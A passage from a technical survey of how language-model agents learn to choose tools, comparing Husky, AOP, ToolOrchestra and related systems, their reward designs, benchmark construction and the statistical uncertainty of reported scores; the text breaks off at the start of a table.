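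A plausible error, such as the area of the District of Columbia given in place of Washington State's, is harder for the selector to learn from. If GPT-4 had accepted such a figure, its final answer would usually have been wrong, and Kim and colleagues' check would have discarded the solution. The kept examples therefore contain few plausible errors, and the selector gets almost no training in rejecting them.

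## Training the choice of tool on its results

A selector trained by imitation learns to choose the tools its teacher used, even when other tools would have worked better. Developers can instead train on the results of running the tools. AOP, the system that uses GPT-4o for every role, trains a small model on these results to predict whether a tool can solve a step before the system calls it. ToolOrchestra and several later systems train the selector itself by reinforcement learning.

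### Predicting success before a call

AOP's selector starts by writing a complete plan that gives each step's tool, the reason for choosing that tool and the earlier steps that the step depends on. The selector has only a one-line description of each tool, such as "Answer math questions by reasoning step-by-step", instead of detailed rules like Husky's. The worked example in its prompt assigns the calculation of 1% of China's population to the math tool, while Husky's rules would assign it to code.

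Li and colleagues set three conditions for a good plan. One tool must be able to complete each step, the steps together must include everything important in the question, and no step may be irrelevant or repeat another. The obvious way to test the first condition is to send every step to every tool, but with m steps and n tools this takes m × n calls. They trained a small model to predict the result instead:

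1. The selector split training questions into steps and picked two of the four tools for each step.
2. Both tools attempted the step.
3. A language model with a grading prompt, called the scorer, gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness, relevance and completeness. A fixed table converted the three grades into one score from 0 to 8.
4. The small model learned to predict this score from the wording of the step and the description of the tool.

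The small model is better described as a predictor, though the paper calls it a reward model. An existing program turns the step and the description into 384 numbers each, and three trainable layers turn these 768 numbers into a score. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted score and the scorer's, after which the scorer is no longer used.

The conversion table puts correctness first. A fully correct response gets at least 5 unless it fails completely on relevance or completeness, while a partly correct one gets at most 4. AOP uses the predictions as follows:

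- If the selector's choice of tool has a predicted score of at least 5, AOP accepts it.
- If the score is lower, the predictor scores all four tools. When even the best gets 1 or less, the selector has to replace the step.
- If the best score is in between, AOP compares the step with records of steps that each tool has solved before. When it finds a similar one, it rewords the new step to match. Otherwise, it splits the step into simpler ones.

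For example, a search for the melting points of tin and copper may fail because it covers two metals, so AOP should split it into two searches.

A plan checker, a language model with its own prompt, handles the other two conditions. In one example, a question says that a plane can carry 300 passengers, but the plan asks how many passengers are on a full flight without giving that number. The checker reports the omission, and the selector adds the number. In early experiments, more than 15% of plans left something out or repeated something, despite instructions to the selector to avoid both.

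These checks would probably miss the ambiguity in the step "Find the area of Washington". The predictor receives only the step and the tool's description, and this step looks like an ordinary search. The plan checker also receives the question, but "Washington" is ambiguous there too. Both checks run before the search, so neither can detect that the search returned the area of the wrong place.

### AOP's results and costs

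Li and colleagues tested AOP on the 292 HuskyQA questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table shows the average tokens and time per question, calculated from their totals.

| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 33.3 | 400 | 7 |
| Plan without checks | 30.0 | 2,700 | 18 |
| Every tool tried on every step | 35.2 | 12,900 | 79 |
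| ReAct | 37.6 | 9,100 | 39 |
| Husky-style loop | 39.6 | 3,400 | 36 |
| AOP | 43.7 | 5,100 | 41 |

AOP's lead over the Husky-style loop is about 12 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so this result alone could be due to chance. But AOP also led the best alternative by 5 points on questions from both DROP and IIRC, which makes a real advantage more likely. AOP used about 50% more tokens than the Husky-style loop and nearly 14 times as many as GPT-4o alone.

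GPT-4o did slightly better alone than with tools and an unchecked plan. Trying every tool took many tool calls and helped little, probably because switching tools doesn't fix a bad step.

Tests that removed parts of AOP also show that making sure the steps contained the right information mattered at least as much as checking which tool received them. Accuracy fell to 36.6% without the plan checker, 38.7% without the predictor and 41.1% without the records of solved steps. The quality of the predictor's training data mattered too. When people rather than a language model graded the responses, accuracy rose to 46.9%, and training all of the predictor's layers raised it to 47.9%.

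*AgentOrch* (2026) provides separate evidence for checking plans early. In its tests, models write a whole workflow before any tool runs and can then revise it. When three of the models received only the errors that software could find before running the workflow, they made 75.5% of the improvement they made with feedback from running it.

### Descriptions and records of past successes

A selector can learn about a tool from a description or from records of steps the tool has solved. Li and colleagues compared the two on HuskyQA. The scores were 31.8% with descriptions alone, 16.8% with records alone, and 43.7% with both. Records probably don't show well what else a tool can do, but they can show how to word a step once the tool's general purpose is clear.

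Two of the paper's experiments give different estimates of how much adding records helps. AOP scored 41.1% when Li and colleagues removed the records, but 31.8% when they reported results for descriptions alone. They don't explain the difference, so the records could add anywhere from 2.6 to 11.9 points.

The wording of the descriptions had a smaller effect. The result was 40.4% with descriptions written by a language model, 43.7% with those adapted from Husky, and 44.2% with those written by an expert.

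### Learning from groups of attempts

AOP's predictor needs a grade for each step. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the whole attempt, and no teacher has to solve the task first. Most of the systems below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their paper on DeepSeekMath, the model behind Husky's math expert. For each task:

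1. The selector makes several attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward, R.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage:

   A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

4. Training makes the selector's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and its choices in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

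GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let r be the probability of the selector's output under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, making a good attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit in that update.

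In the previous section's example, math is right 70% of the time and code 90%, but a selector that imitates GPT-4 always chooses math. Suppose that a selector instead practises with GRPO, starting with math in 80% of its attempts and getting a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Attempts with math average 0.70, 0.04 below the mean, and attempts with code average 0.90, 0.16 above it. Training therefore shifts the selector towards code, and the average for code stays above the mean as long as the selector still uses math.

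This works only if the selector sometimes tries code. If it chose code 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would include it. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use tools for examining images, says that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens behaviour that fine-tuning already introduced.

GRPO's other weakness is that every step in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a selector makes three useful calls and one pointless one and still gets the right answer, training makes all four calls more likely.

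### When only the final answer counts

Much of the early work trained a model to use a single tool. In March 2025, Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, taught models to search, and ToRL, by Xuefeng Li and colleagues, taught them to run Python during mathematical reasoning. A model with one tool has to learn when to use it and what input to give it, but not which tool to choose. In April 2025, ToolRL, by Qian and colleagues, studied how to design the reward.

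When a model has several tools, a reward for the final answer may give too little guidance early in training. In pilot runs for *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably picked the right tools. The paper therefore also compares the names of the tools a model calls with those in a reference solution. This gives quicker feedback, but it could penalise a sensible alternative, such as using the code tool where the reference uses the math tool.

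A reward for the final answer also doesn't discourage needless calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8 during this kind of training. The final figure was higher than the paper's estimate of the most calls a model could reasonably need to answer correctly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, showed that a model can learn to call a tool for an irrelevant reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from Python. In one version, every factual question began with a made-up label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then added the label to school math problems from GSM8K, which search does not help solve.

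| Training | Search rate, no label (%) | Search rate, label (%) | Correct, no label (%) | Correct, label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label in training | 0.1 | 1.5 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| Label on factual questions | 0.9 | 40.1 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Label, with a penalty for needless calls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 88.8 | 92.8 |

The label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a test of final answers would barely have detected the problem.

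The model did not learn a similar habit from labels that suggested code. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that, during training, the model's accuracy rose on factual questions but hardly changed on math problems. A tool may have to improve a model's answers before the model can learn a bad reason for using it. The label's meaning also mattered, because code-like labels on the factual questions led to very few extra searches.

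With another misleading label, the effect was clear when at least 80% of the examples containing it were paired with search, and it almost disappeared at 70% or below. The experiments were small and artificial, with one training run per condition, so the exact threshold may not apply elsewhere. Still, ordinary training data can contain similar patterns, such as the lack of searches in Husky's numerical examples.

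### Penalties for needless calls

The penalty in the last row of the table comes from a second model, GPT-5 Nano, which judges whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. If it could have, the attempt loses 0.5 points:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each needless call.

This penalty removed the unwanted searches without lowering accuracy, but it is quite severe, because a right answer with two needless calls gets the same reward as a wrong answer with none. The method also depends on the judge. If GPT-5 Nano classifies a fact as one that a 7-billion-parameter model should know, but the smaller model doesn't know it, training will discourage a search that model needs.

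A simpler option is to penalize every tool call by the same amount. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, points out that this penalty is the same for languages the model can't read as for those it can. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adds that a strong penalty early in training may make a model stop trying tools before it has learned when they help.

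OTC, which Wang and colleagues introduced in April 2025, compares attempts at the same question and favours those that reach the right answer with the fewest tool calls. *Translate-R1* objects that this also rewards lucky guesses, such as when the model correctly answers a question in a language it doesn't understand.

Methods that penalise calls whenever any attempt without a tool succeeds have the same weakness. Suppose that a question has four possible answers and that eight attempts guess at random without using a tool. The chance that at least one is right is

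1 − 0.75⁸ = 90%,

so the method would nearly always conclude that the tool was unnecessary. *Translate-R1* applies the penalty only after a set number of attempts without the tool have succeeded. If the threshold were five out of eight, random guessing would reach it only about 3% of the time.

*Synthesize and Reward* sets a budget, B, based on the number of calls in a reference solution, and penalises only the calls beyond it. For n calls, the penalty is

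α × max(0, n − B) / B,

where α controls its strength. With a budget of three for the map question, two searches and a calculation would cost nothing, while six calls would cost α. For tasks that need no tools, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 if it makes any.

Before reinforcement learning begins, *ToolVision* measures how much the model needs tools for each question by having it attempt the question with and without them. Training then gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions the model answered correctly with tools but rarely without them. The comparison with and without tools measures what the model itself can do, unlike GPT-5 Nano's judgement. It can go out of date, because the model may learn during training to answer some of the questions without tools.

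### ToolOrchestra's reward

Counting calls works well when all calls cost about the same. ToolOrchestra's tools range from a Python interpreter to GPT-5, so its reward counts money and time instead. For each attempt, the software records:

- whether the attempt solved the task;
- its cost in money, as a negative number;
- the time it took, as a negative number;
- how many times it called each tool.

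It rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each by a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user cares about that quantity, and adds the results. A failed attempt gets 0 whatever it cost.

Suppose that the selector makes four attempts at a task, and that correctness and cost each have a weight of 1 while everything else has 0. Three attempts succeed, at 10, 30 and 50 cents, and the fourth fails at 5 cents. The scaled cost of the 10-cent attempt is

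(50 − 10) / (50 − 5) = 0.89,

so its reward is 1.89. The group's mean reward is 1.08 and its standard deviation is 0.70.

| Attempt | Scaled correctness | Scaled cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved for 10 cents | 1 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 1.15 |
| Solved for 30 cents | 1 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.52 |
| Solved for 50 cents | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Failed for 5 cents | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.55 |

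The most expensive correct attempt has a negative advantage, so training makes the selector less likely to repeat it, though the effect is much smaller than for the failed attempt. With no weight on cost, all three correct attempts would have an advantage of 0.58, and training would not favor the cheapest.

Training can still favor an attempt that costs 50 cents. If only that attempt had solved the task, its reward would still be 1, but its advantage would be 1.73. The selector can therefore learn to spend more on hard tasks than on easy ones. If all four attempts had succeeded, their rewards would differ only because of cost.

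The weights for individual tools let users express other preferences. In one example from Su and colleagues, a company employee with confidential data wants to avoid outside services, so local search and two models that can run on the company's own server get a weight of 1. One drawback is that the reward rises with the number of calls to a preferred tool, so an attempt that searches locally six times scores higher than one that searches twice, even if two searches were enough. A limit on outside calls would represent the employee's preference more directly.

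### ToolOrchestra's training and scores

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a public set of reasoning questions and on about 4,000 artificial tasks in ten fields, including travel, medicine and finance. A language model wrote the databases, tools and tasks for these fields. The selector could take up to 50 turns on a task, and GPT-5 judged answers such as names and dates. Training skipped groups of attempts with nearly equal rewards, since these contain little information about which choices were better.

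They also removed any artificial task that a model could solve without taking an action. The remaining tasks all give practice with tools, but none teaches the selector not to use them. It has to learn that from the reasoning questions and the cost reward.

The table gives their results from November 2025. The tests are the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are very hard and cover many subjects; FRAMES, whose factual questions each require information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Cost and time are averages per question over the first two tests.

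| Selector and tools | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all tools | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Trained selector, all tools | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The basic tools are search, Python and functions for particular tasks, such as checking a flight's status. The full set adds other language models, including GPT-5.

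The trained selector did slightly better than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. The selector could call GPT-5, so this result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model is more capable than GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to the other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by 25.9 points, and training added another 6.5. Training had a proportionally larger effect on cost, cutting it by two thirds compared with the untrained model using the same tools.

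Su and colleagues did not report results for a selector trained on correctness alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from the cost reward. Training on correctness alone might also make a selector cheaper, by teaching it to avoid calls that don't work.

### Giving credit to single decisions

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the cost reward separately. It also addressed a problem with GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Its selector, based on Qwen2.5-7B, works towards one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. On the map question, the first milestone might be to find both states' areas. The selector plans the steps for that milestone, gives each one to an expert model and runs independent steps in parallel. It reads the results before choosing the next milestone.

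During training, the software returns to a point in the middle of an attempt, has the selector make a different decision there and continues to the end. It starts with two complete attempts at each task and adds up to 16 branches. Since the branches at a given point share the same history, differences between them say more about the decision than a comparison of unrelated attempts would. Each decision gets three rewards:

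- The performance reward depends on how many of the attempts that followed from the decision succeeded.
- The cost reward compares the decision's later costs with those of its alternatives.
- The completeness reward is 1 if the plan has the right format and runs, and 0 otherwise.

The performance reward depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. It is the probability that a decision has a better chance of success than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92, and four in four give more than 0.99. A decision with a 50% success rate can therefore get a higher reward than one that succeeded in its only attempt. This protects against luck, but it means the reward measures confidence that a decision can work more than how often it works.

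The next table shows the effect of changing parts of the method. Each cell gives the average score, followed by the number of tokens the expert models generated per task, in thousands, with the more expensive model's tokens counted twice.

| Version | Math | Household and shopping tasks | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 / 6.2 | 66.5 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 10.4 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 / 11.3 | 65.1 / 5.7 | 13.5 / 12.9 |
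| Separate attempts instead of branches | 48.8 / 7.8 | 62.3 / 4.4 | 10.0 / 11.8 |
| Rewards added before comparison | 50.5 / 7.2 | 64.5 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 10.9 |
| No milestones | 46.3 / 8.5 | 60.7 / 6.1 | 10.3 / 13.2 |

In these tests, the system used 24% to 82% more tokens without the cost reward and scored slightly lower, so saving money did not reduce accuracy. Comparing branches with a shared history also helped on all three kinds of task, which supports giving credit to individual decisions.

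Liu and colleagues (fourth row) calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages, while ToolOrchestra adds the rewards before calculating an advantage. Adding the rewards first lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points in Liu and colleagues' system. ToolOrchestra may not have this problem, since it puts every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding.

E³-Orch had the highest score on all seven of its tests, beating the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points. With Qwen2.5-7B as the expert model, it scored 20.5% on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, while the next best system scored 17.2%. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 26.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the next best system scored 24.1%. It also scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as many points per token as the best alternative. The comparison did not include ToolOrchestra, and the two papers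 used different expert models, so their scores don't show which training method is better.

The selector also had little variety to choose from in the experiments. In the standard configuration, the "weaker" and "stronger" experts were both Qwen2.5-7B, but the stronger one could read twice as much text. The selector did learn to distinguish between them. During training, the weaker expert's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on math problems and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. But choosing between these two experts is easier than choosing among code, math, search and commonsense tools.

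### Cheaper ways to learn from results

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, and ToolOrchestra's training used 16 H100 graphics processors. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried two simpler methods. Their selector, AOrchestra, can only delegate a step or finish. To delegate, it assembles an expert for that step by writing an instruction, selecting the relevant context, and choosing the tools and the model. With Gemini-3-Flash in every role and no training, it solved 80.0% of 165 GAIA tasks, compared with 66.1% for the best other framework using the same model.

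In a test on 50 of these tasks, experts solved 86% when they received only the instruction, 84% when they also received the full history, and 96% when they received selected parts of it. Husky passes its full history to each expert, but its histories are much shorter.

In one of their training methods, imitation, Ruan and colleagues replaced the selector with Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned it on 2,000 trajectories from Gemini-3-Flash. Its accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but the average cost of a task, which imitation did not penalize, rose from $0.36 to $0.68. The fine-tuned model made 56% more attempts, which probably explains some of the gain in accuracy.

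Their other method uses results to revise the selector's instructions, leaving its weights unchanged. In each of five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read six trajectories, with their scores and costs, and revised the instructions. When the selector could choose among several models, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The gain in accuracy is only five tasks and could be due to chance. Using Gemini-3-Flash for every step cost more, at $0.79, but was also more accurate, at 80.0%.

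Developers can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *AgentOrch* fine-tuned five models on 3,000 tasks with complete reference workflows, and all five got better at writing workflows. Reinforcement learning then reduced the error rate of four of them, by 11.2 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B, but only two gave correct final answers more often.

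## Testing whether the answers are right

The usual test of a system like Husky is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. This accuracy measures how well a system combines tools only if the questions need more than one tool.

### Questions that one tool can answer

Many well-known question sets don't test how well a system chooses between tools. A system that always chose math could in principle answer every school word problem in GSM8K, and one that always chose search could answer most of HotpotQA's factual questions.

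Some questions barely need tools. Kim and colleagues gave StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions to Tulu 2 7B, a small general model, which got 68.0% right by writing out its reasoning without tools. When the same model used tools through ReAct, ReWOO or Chameleon, it scored between 58.0% and 62.0%. The three versions of Husky scored between 67.3% and 71.3%, but the test had only 300 questions, so this is no clear improvement over 68.0%.

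Other sets required several tools, but some combined programs so artificially that the reasoning was shallow, and others needed tools that Husky lacks. Kim and colleagues therefore made three "mixed-tool" sets: HuskyQA and rewritten versions of two older sets, DROP and IIRC.

### Building HuskyQA

The questions in HuskyQA leave out facts that the solver needs. The procedure for writing them had four stages:

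1. The researchers listed 40 topics, such as the areas of states, the heights of skyscrapers and the melting points of solids.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote ten factual questions on each topic, with all the answers in the same unit.
3. Software looked up each answer on Google, and a language model turned it into a statement, such as one giving the area of Texas.
4. GPT-4 took each pair of statements within a topic and wrote a math question that depends on both numbers but mentions neither.

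Each topic's ten statements make 45 pairs, so the 40 topics produced 1,800 questions. Thirty topics were for training and ten for testing. (The paper lists only eight test topics, but 450 test questions at 45 per topic means there were ten, and its examples include two unlisted topics, stadium capacities and footballers' market values.) People then checked whether each test question made sense and worked out its answer, which left 292 of the 450.

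Nearly all of HuskyQA's questions require finding two figures of the same kind and then calculating with them. A system that always searched twice, ran one program and stopped would choose suitable tools for most of them. HuskyQA is therefore more a test of finding missing facts and using them correctly than of choosing among four tools.

Some questions don't require a search. One question is how many senators will attend a conference that invites 40% of United States senators and 25% of Mexican senators. A model that has memorized the sizes of the two senates, 100 and 128, can calculate 40 + 32 = 72.

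### Separating DROP and IIRC from their passages

DROP and IIRC originally came with Wikipedia passages. Many of their questions make no sense without the passage, because they refer to "the game" or "the city". Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the questions so that a person could answer them using Google instead of the passage. For a sports question, it added the names of the two teams and a detail that identifies the game, such as the length of a field goal. For a historical question, it replaced vague references with names and sometimes added a date. They instructed it not to include any detail that would give away the answer.

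For example, one DROP question is who scored the first touchdown of the game. The new version specifies the game between the Oakland Raiders and the Houston Texans in which Sebastian Janikowski kicked field goals of 33 and 30 yards. It still needs only search, unlike the earlier question about Marcedes Lewis's longest and shortest touchdowns, which also needs subtraction. Even the mixed-tool sets therefore contain questions that one tool can answer.

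The tests use 200 rewritten questions from each set. The paper describes human checks only for HuskyQA, so some of the rewritten questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.

### Husky against other open systems

The table compares the version of Husky that uses a Llama 2 7B selector with GPT-4 and the best of five other open systems (ReAct, ReWOO, Chameleon, FireAct and Lumos). On the mixed sets, the only other open systems were ReAct and Lumos. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

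| Test | Type of question | Did Husky train on this set? | Best other open system | Husky | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Numerical | Yes | 64.4 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Numerical | Yes | 30.3 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Numerical | No | 53.7 | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| MathQA | Numerical | No | 39.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| TabMWP | Tabular | Yes | 72.0 | 77.6 | 96.2 |
| FinQA | Tabular | Yes | 18.7 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
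| TAT-QA | Tabular | No | 41.0 | 42.2 | 73.1 |
| MultimodalQA | Tabular | No | 44.2 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
| Bamboogle | Factual | No | 52.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| HotpotQA | Factual | No | 27.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| StrategyQA | Factual | Yes | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| DROP (rewritten) | Mixed | Yes | 21.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| IIRC (rewritten) | Mixed | Yes | 30.5 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| HuskyQA | Mixed | Yes | 9.6 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

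Husky beat the other open systems on all 14 tests. Every system used Husky's tools, so Husky's lead can't come from having a better calculator or search engine. When Lumos called a calculator, for instance, the software sent the request to Husky's code expert.

The control doesn't remove all of Husky's advantages. Husky's selector was fine-tuned, while ReAct, ReWOO and Chameleon used a model that was only given examples in its prompt. Husky's training also included training questions from eight of the 14 sets. The experts were trained on steps worded in Husky's style, so they may have handled other systems' steps less well.

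The six datasets that Husky was not trained on are a fairer test. Its lead over the best alternative on these ranged from 1.2 points on TAT-QA to 9.8 on MathQA. The HotpotQA result is especially good evidence for Husky, because FireAct scored five points lower even though it was trained on HotpotQA.

The paper's summary slightly overstates Husky's results. It reports improvements of 10 to 20 points on all four numerical datasets, but Husky led ReWOO by only 4.5 points on DeepMind Mathematics. On MultimodalQA, the versions of Husky with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B selectors scored 41.2% and 43.7%, below FireAct's 44.2%.

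### Where GPT-4 was ahead

GPT-4 scored higher than Husky on eight of the 14 tests, including all four that used tables, where it led by 12 to 31 points. A question about a table usually includes the figures needed to answer it, so GPT-4 could read them and calculate without searching. It also led by 14 points on GSM8K and 12 on MATH.

Husky's lead of nearly 11 points over GPT-4 on DeepMind Mathematics is plausible, since Husky could run Python and GPT-4 could not. GPT-4's score on MathQA is harder to explain. DeepSeekMath, the model behind Husky's math expert, averaged 52.5% on MathQA by itself, nine points above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was well ahead of it on GSM8K and MATH. Faulty reference answers or differences in how the models presented their answers may partly explain this, so MathQA is weak evidence that Husky was better at math.

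### Did 7-billion-parameter models match GPT-4?

Kim and colleagues write that Husky "matches or even exceeds" frontier models such as GPT-4 on mixed-tool questions. They tested four OpenAI models and three versions of Husky.

| System | DROP (rewritten) | IIRC (rewritten) | HuskyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
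| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Husky, Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| Husky, Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Husky, Llama 3 8B | 26.0 | 33.5 | 20.9 |

The scores are close, but the systems had very different resources. The OpenAI models wrote out their reasoning and had no search engine or Python, although the questions deliberately omit facts needed to answer them. To answer the map question, GPT-4 would have to remember the areas of Texas and Washington almost exactly. If its figure for Texas were 16 square miles too large, an error of less than 0.01%, the rounded answer would change from 1,972 to 1,973.

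The experiment compares small models that have tools to large ones that don't. It supports the claim that tools and training can make up for a model's smaller size when a question omits facts, but it doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model chooses or uses tools as well as GPT-4 would.

In their tests of AOP, Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o both without tools and in a Husky-style loop, which gives some indication of how much tools would have helped GPT-4.

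| GPT-4o | DROP | IIRC | HuskyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out its reasoning, no tools | 26.0 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Husky-style loop | 28.0 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| AOP | 34.0 | 41.5 | 43.7 |

The simple loop added only 1.5 to 4.0 points, while AOP added 6.5 to 8.1. So GPT-4 would probably have done better with tools, but the gain would depend on how well the system planned its steps.

Husky had also trained on questions from all three mixed sets. The HuskyQA test used different topics, so Husky could not rely on memorised facts, and Kim and colleagues reasonably treat its score as a sign that the strategy carries over to new subjects. However, some of the test topics were very similar to the training topics. Husky trained on the areas of countries and the boiling points of substances, and the test asked about the areas of states and the melting points of solids. More importantly, the pattern of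 two lookups and a calculation was the same in training and in the test.

Practice may also have helped Husky with the format of its answers. The scores above for DROP and IIRC require an exact match with the reference answer. The paper also reports F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and most of Husky's advantage over GPT-4o disappears on that measure. On DROP, GPT-4o and the 13B version of Husky tied at 32.1. On IIRC, GPT-4o scored 37.3 and the versions of Husky scored between 37.2 and 39.1.

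### How much could be chance

A test is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked. If a system gets a share p of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 25% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way on a test of 292 questions, and about 6 points on a test of 200.

The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If the scores are independent, its margin of error is about 7 points on HuskyQA and 8.5 on the DROP and IIRC tests. The smallest version of Husky led the January version of GPT-4 by 0.7, 4 and 5 points on these tests, so none of the leads is clear evidence that Husky was better.

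The same uncertainty weakens the claim that the systems performed equally well. GPT-4o scored 5.1 points higher than the smallest Husky on HuskyQA. The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point lead for Husky to a 12-point lead for GPT-4o.

Since both systems answered the same questions, a comparison question by question would be more precise. Suppose that only the first system gets b questions right and only the second gets c. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n, with a margin of

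1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Husky answered eight more DROP questions correctly than GPT-4, a lead of 4 percentage points. If Husky alone got 19 questions right and GPT-4 alone got 11 right, the margin of error would be 5.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The same lead would be stronger evidence if the two had disagreed on fewer questions.

HuskyQA has a further problem, because its questions aren't independent. The original 450 test questions rely on only 100 facts, and each fact appears in nine of them. If Google returns the wrong height for one skyscraper, a system may lose several questions at once. Suppose that results within a topic have a correlation of 0.05. The 292 questions average 29.2 per topic, so the variance of the score grows by a factor of

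1 + (29.2 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.41,

and the margin rises from 5 points to 7.7.

GPT-4's large leads are much safer. TabMWP has 1,000 test questions, which gives the 18.6-point difference a margin of about 3 points.

### The same questions with a different grader

AOP scored 43.7% on HuskyQA, more than twice Husky's 20.9% on the same 292 questions, but the two scores may not be directly comparable. GPT-4o's score without tools also differs between the two papers. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got 26.0% in Kim and colleagues' test and 35.6% in Li and colleagues' test, a difference of 28 questions that tools can't explain.

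The grading probably explains part of it. Li and colleagues instructed their grader, GPT-4o, to accept responses that added information to the reference answer, to treat tentative answers as definite, and to ignore errors within three decimal places. A response that gives the map difference as "possibly 1,972" would therefore pass. The wording of the prompts and the version of GPT-4o may have differed too.

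A reader also can't correct for the grader by subtracting nine or ten points, because on DROP, GPT-4o got 26.0% in Li and colleagues' test, two points lower than in Kim and colleagues' test. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, since all the systems in a table had the same grader. Li and colleagues' Husky-style loop used GPT-4o throughout, so its 39.6% is a score for Husky's method with a much stronger model, not for Husky itself.

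### Answers that go out of date

A question with a fixed reference answer can become unfair to a system that searches the live web. One HuskyQA question asks how long a team must save to buy Lionel Messi and Kevin De Bruyne, starting with 20 million euros and adding 15 million a year. It gives no date for the players' market values. Suppose that the two were worth 105 million euros together when the researchers recorded the answer, and that their value later fell to 60 million. The number of years, rounded up, would change from

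(105 − 20) / 15 = 5.7, or 6 years

to

(60 − 20) / 15 = 2.7, or 3 years.

A system that found the current values and calculated correctly would get no credit, while a model that relied on outdated training data might. Adding a date to the question helps, as in one about Tesla's and Amazon's revenue in 2021, but sources can still disagree. If a website rounded Washington's area to 71,300 square miles, the answer to the map question would be 1,973.

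Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the tools return. *ToolFailBench* (2026) does this with 1,000 tasks in five professional fields. In the 750 tasks that need a tool, the tool returns a made-up result that contradicts the value a model is likely to remember, so the answer shows which one the model used. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The reference answers can't go out of date, but the test doesn't measure whether a system can find good information. It would also count a model as wrong for rejecting an implausible result, which may be sensible outside the test.

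### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Comparing the same model with and without tools is more informative than comparing Husky with GPT-4. Laboratories publish both scores for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests used for ToolOrchestra. R&D World (2026) collected these scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents in June 2026. The last column shows each gain from tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

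| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
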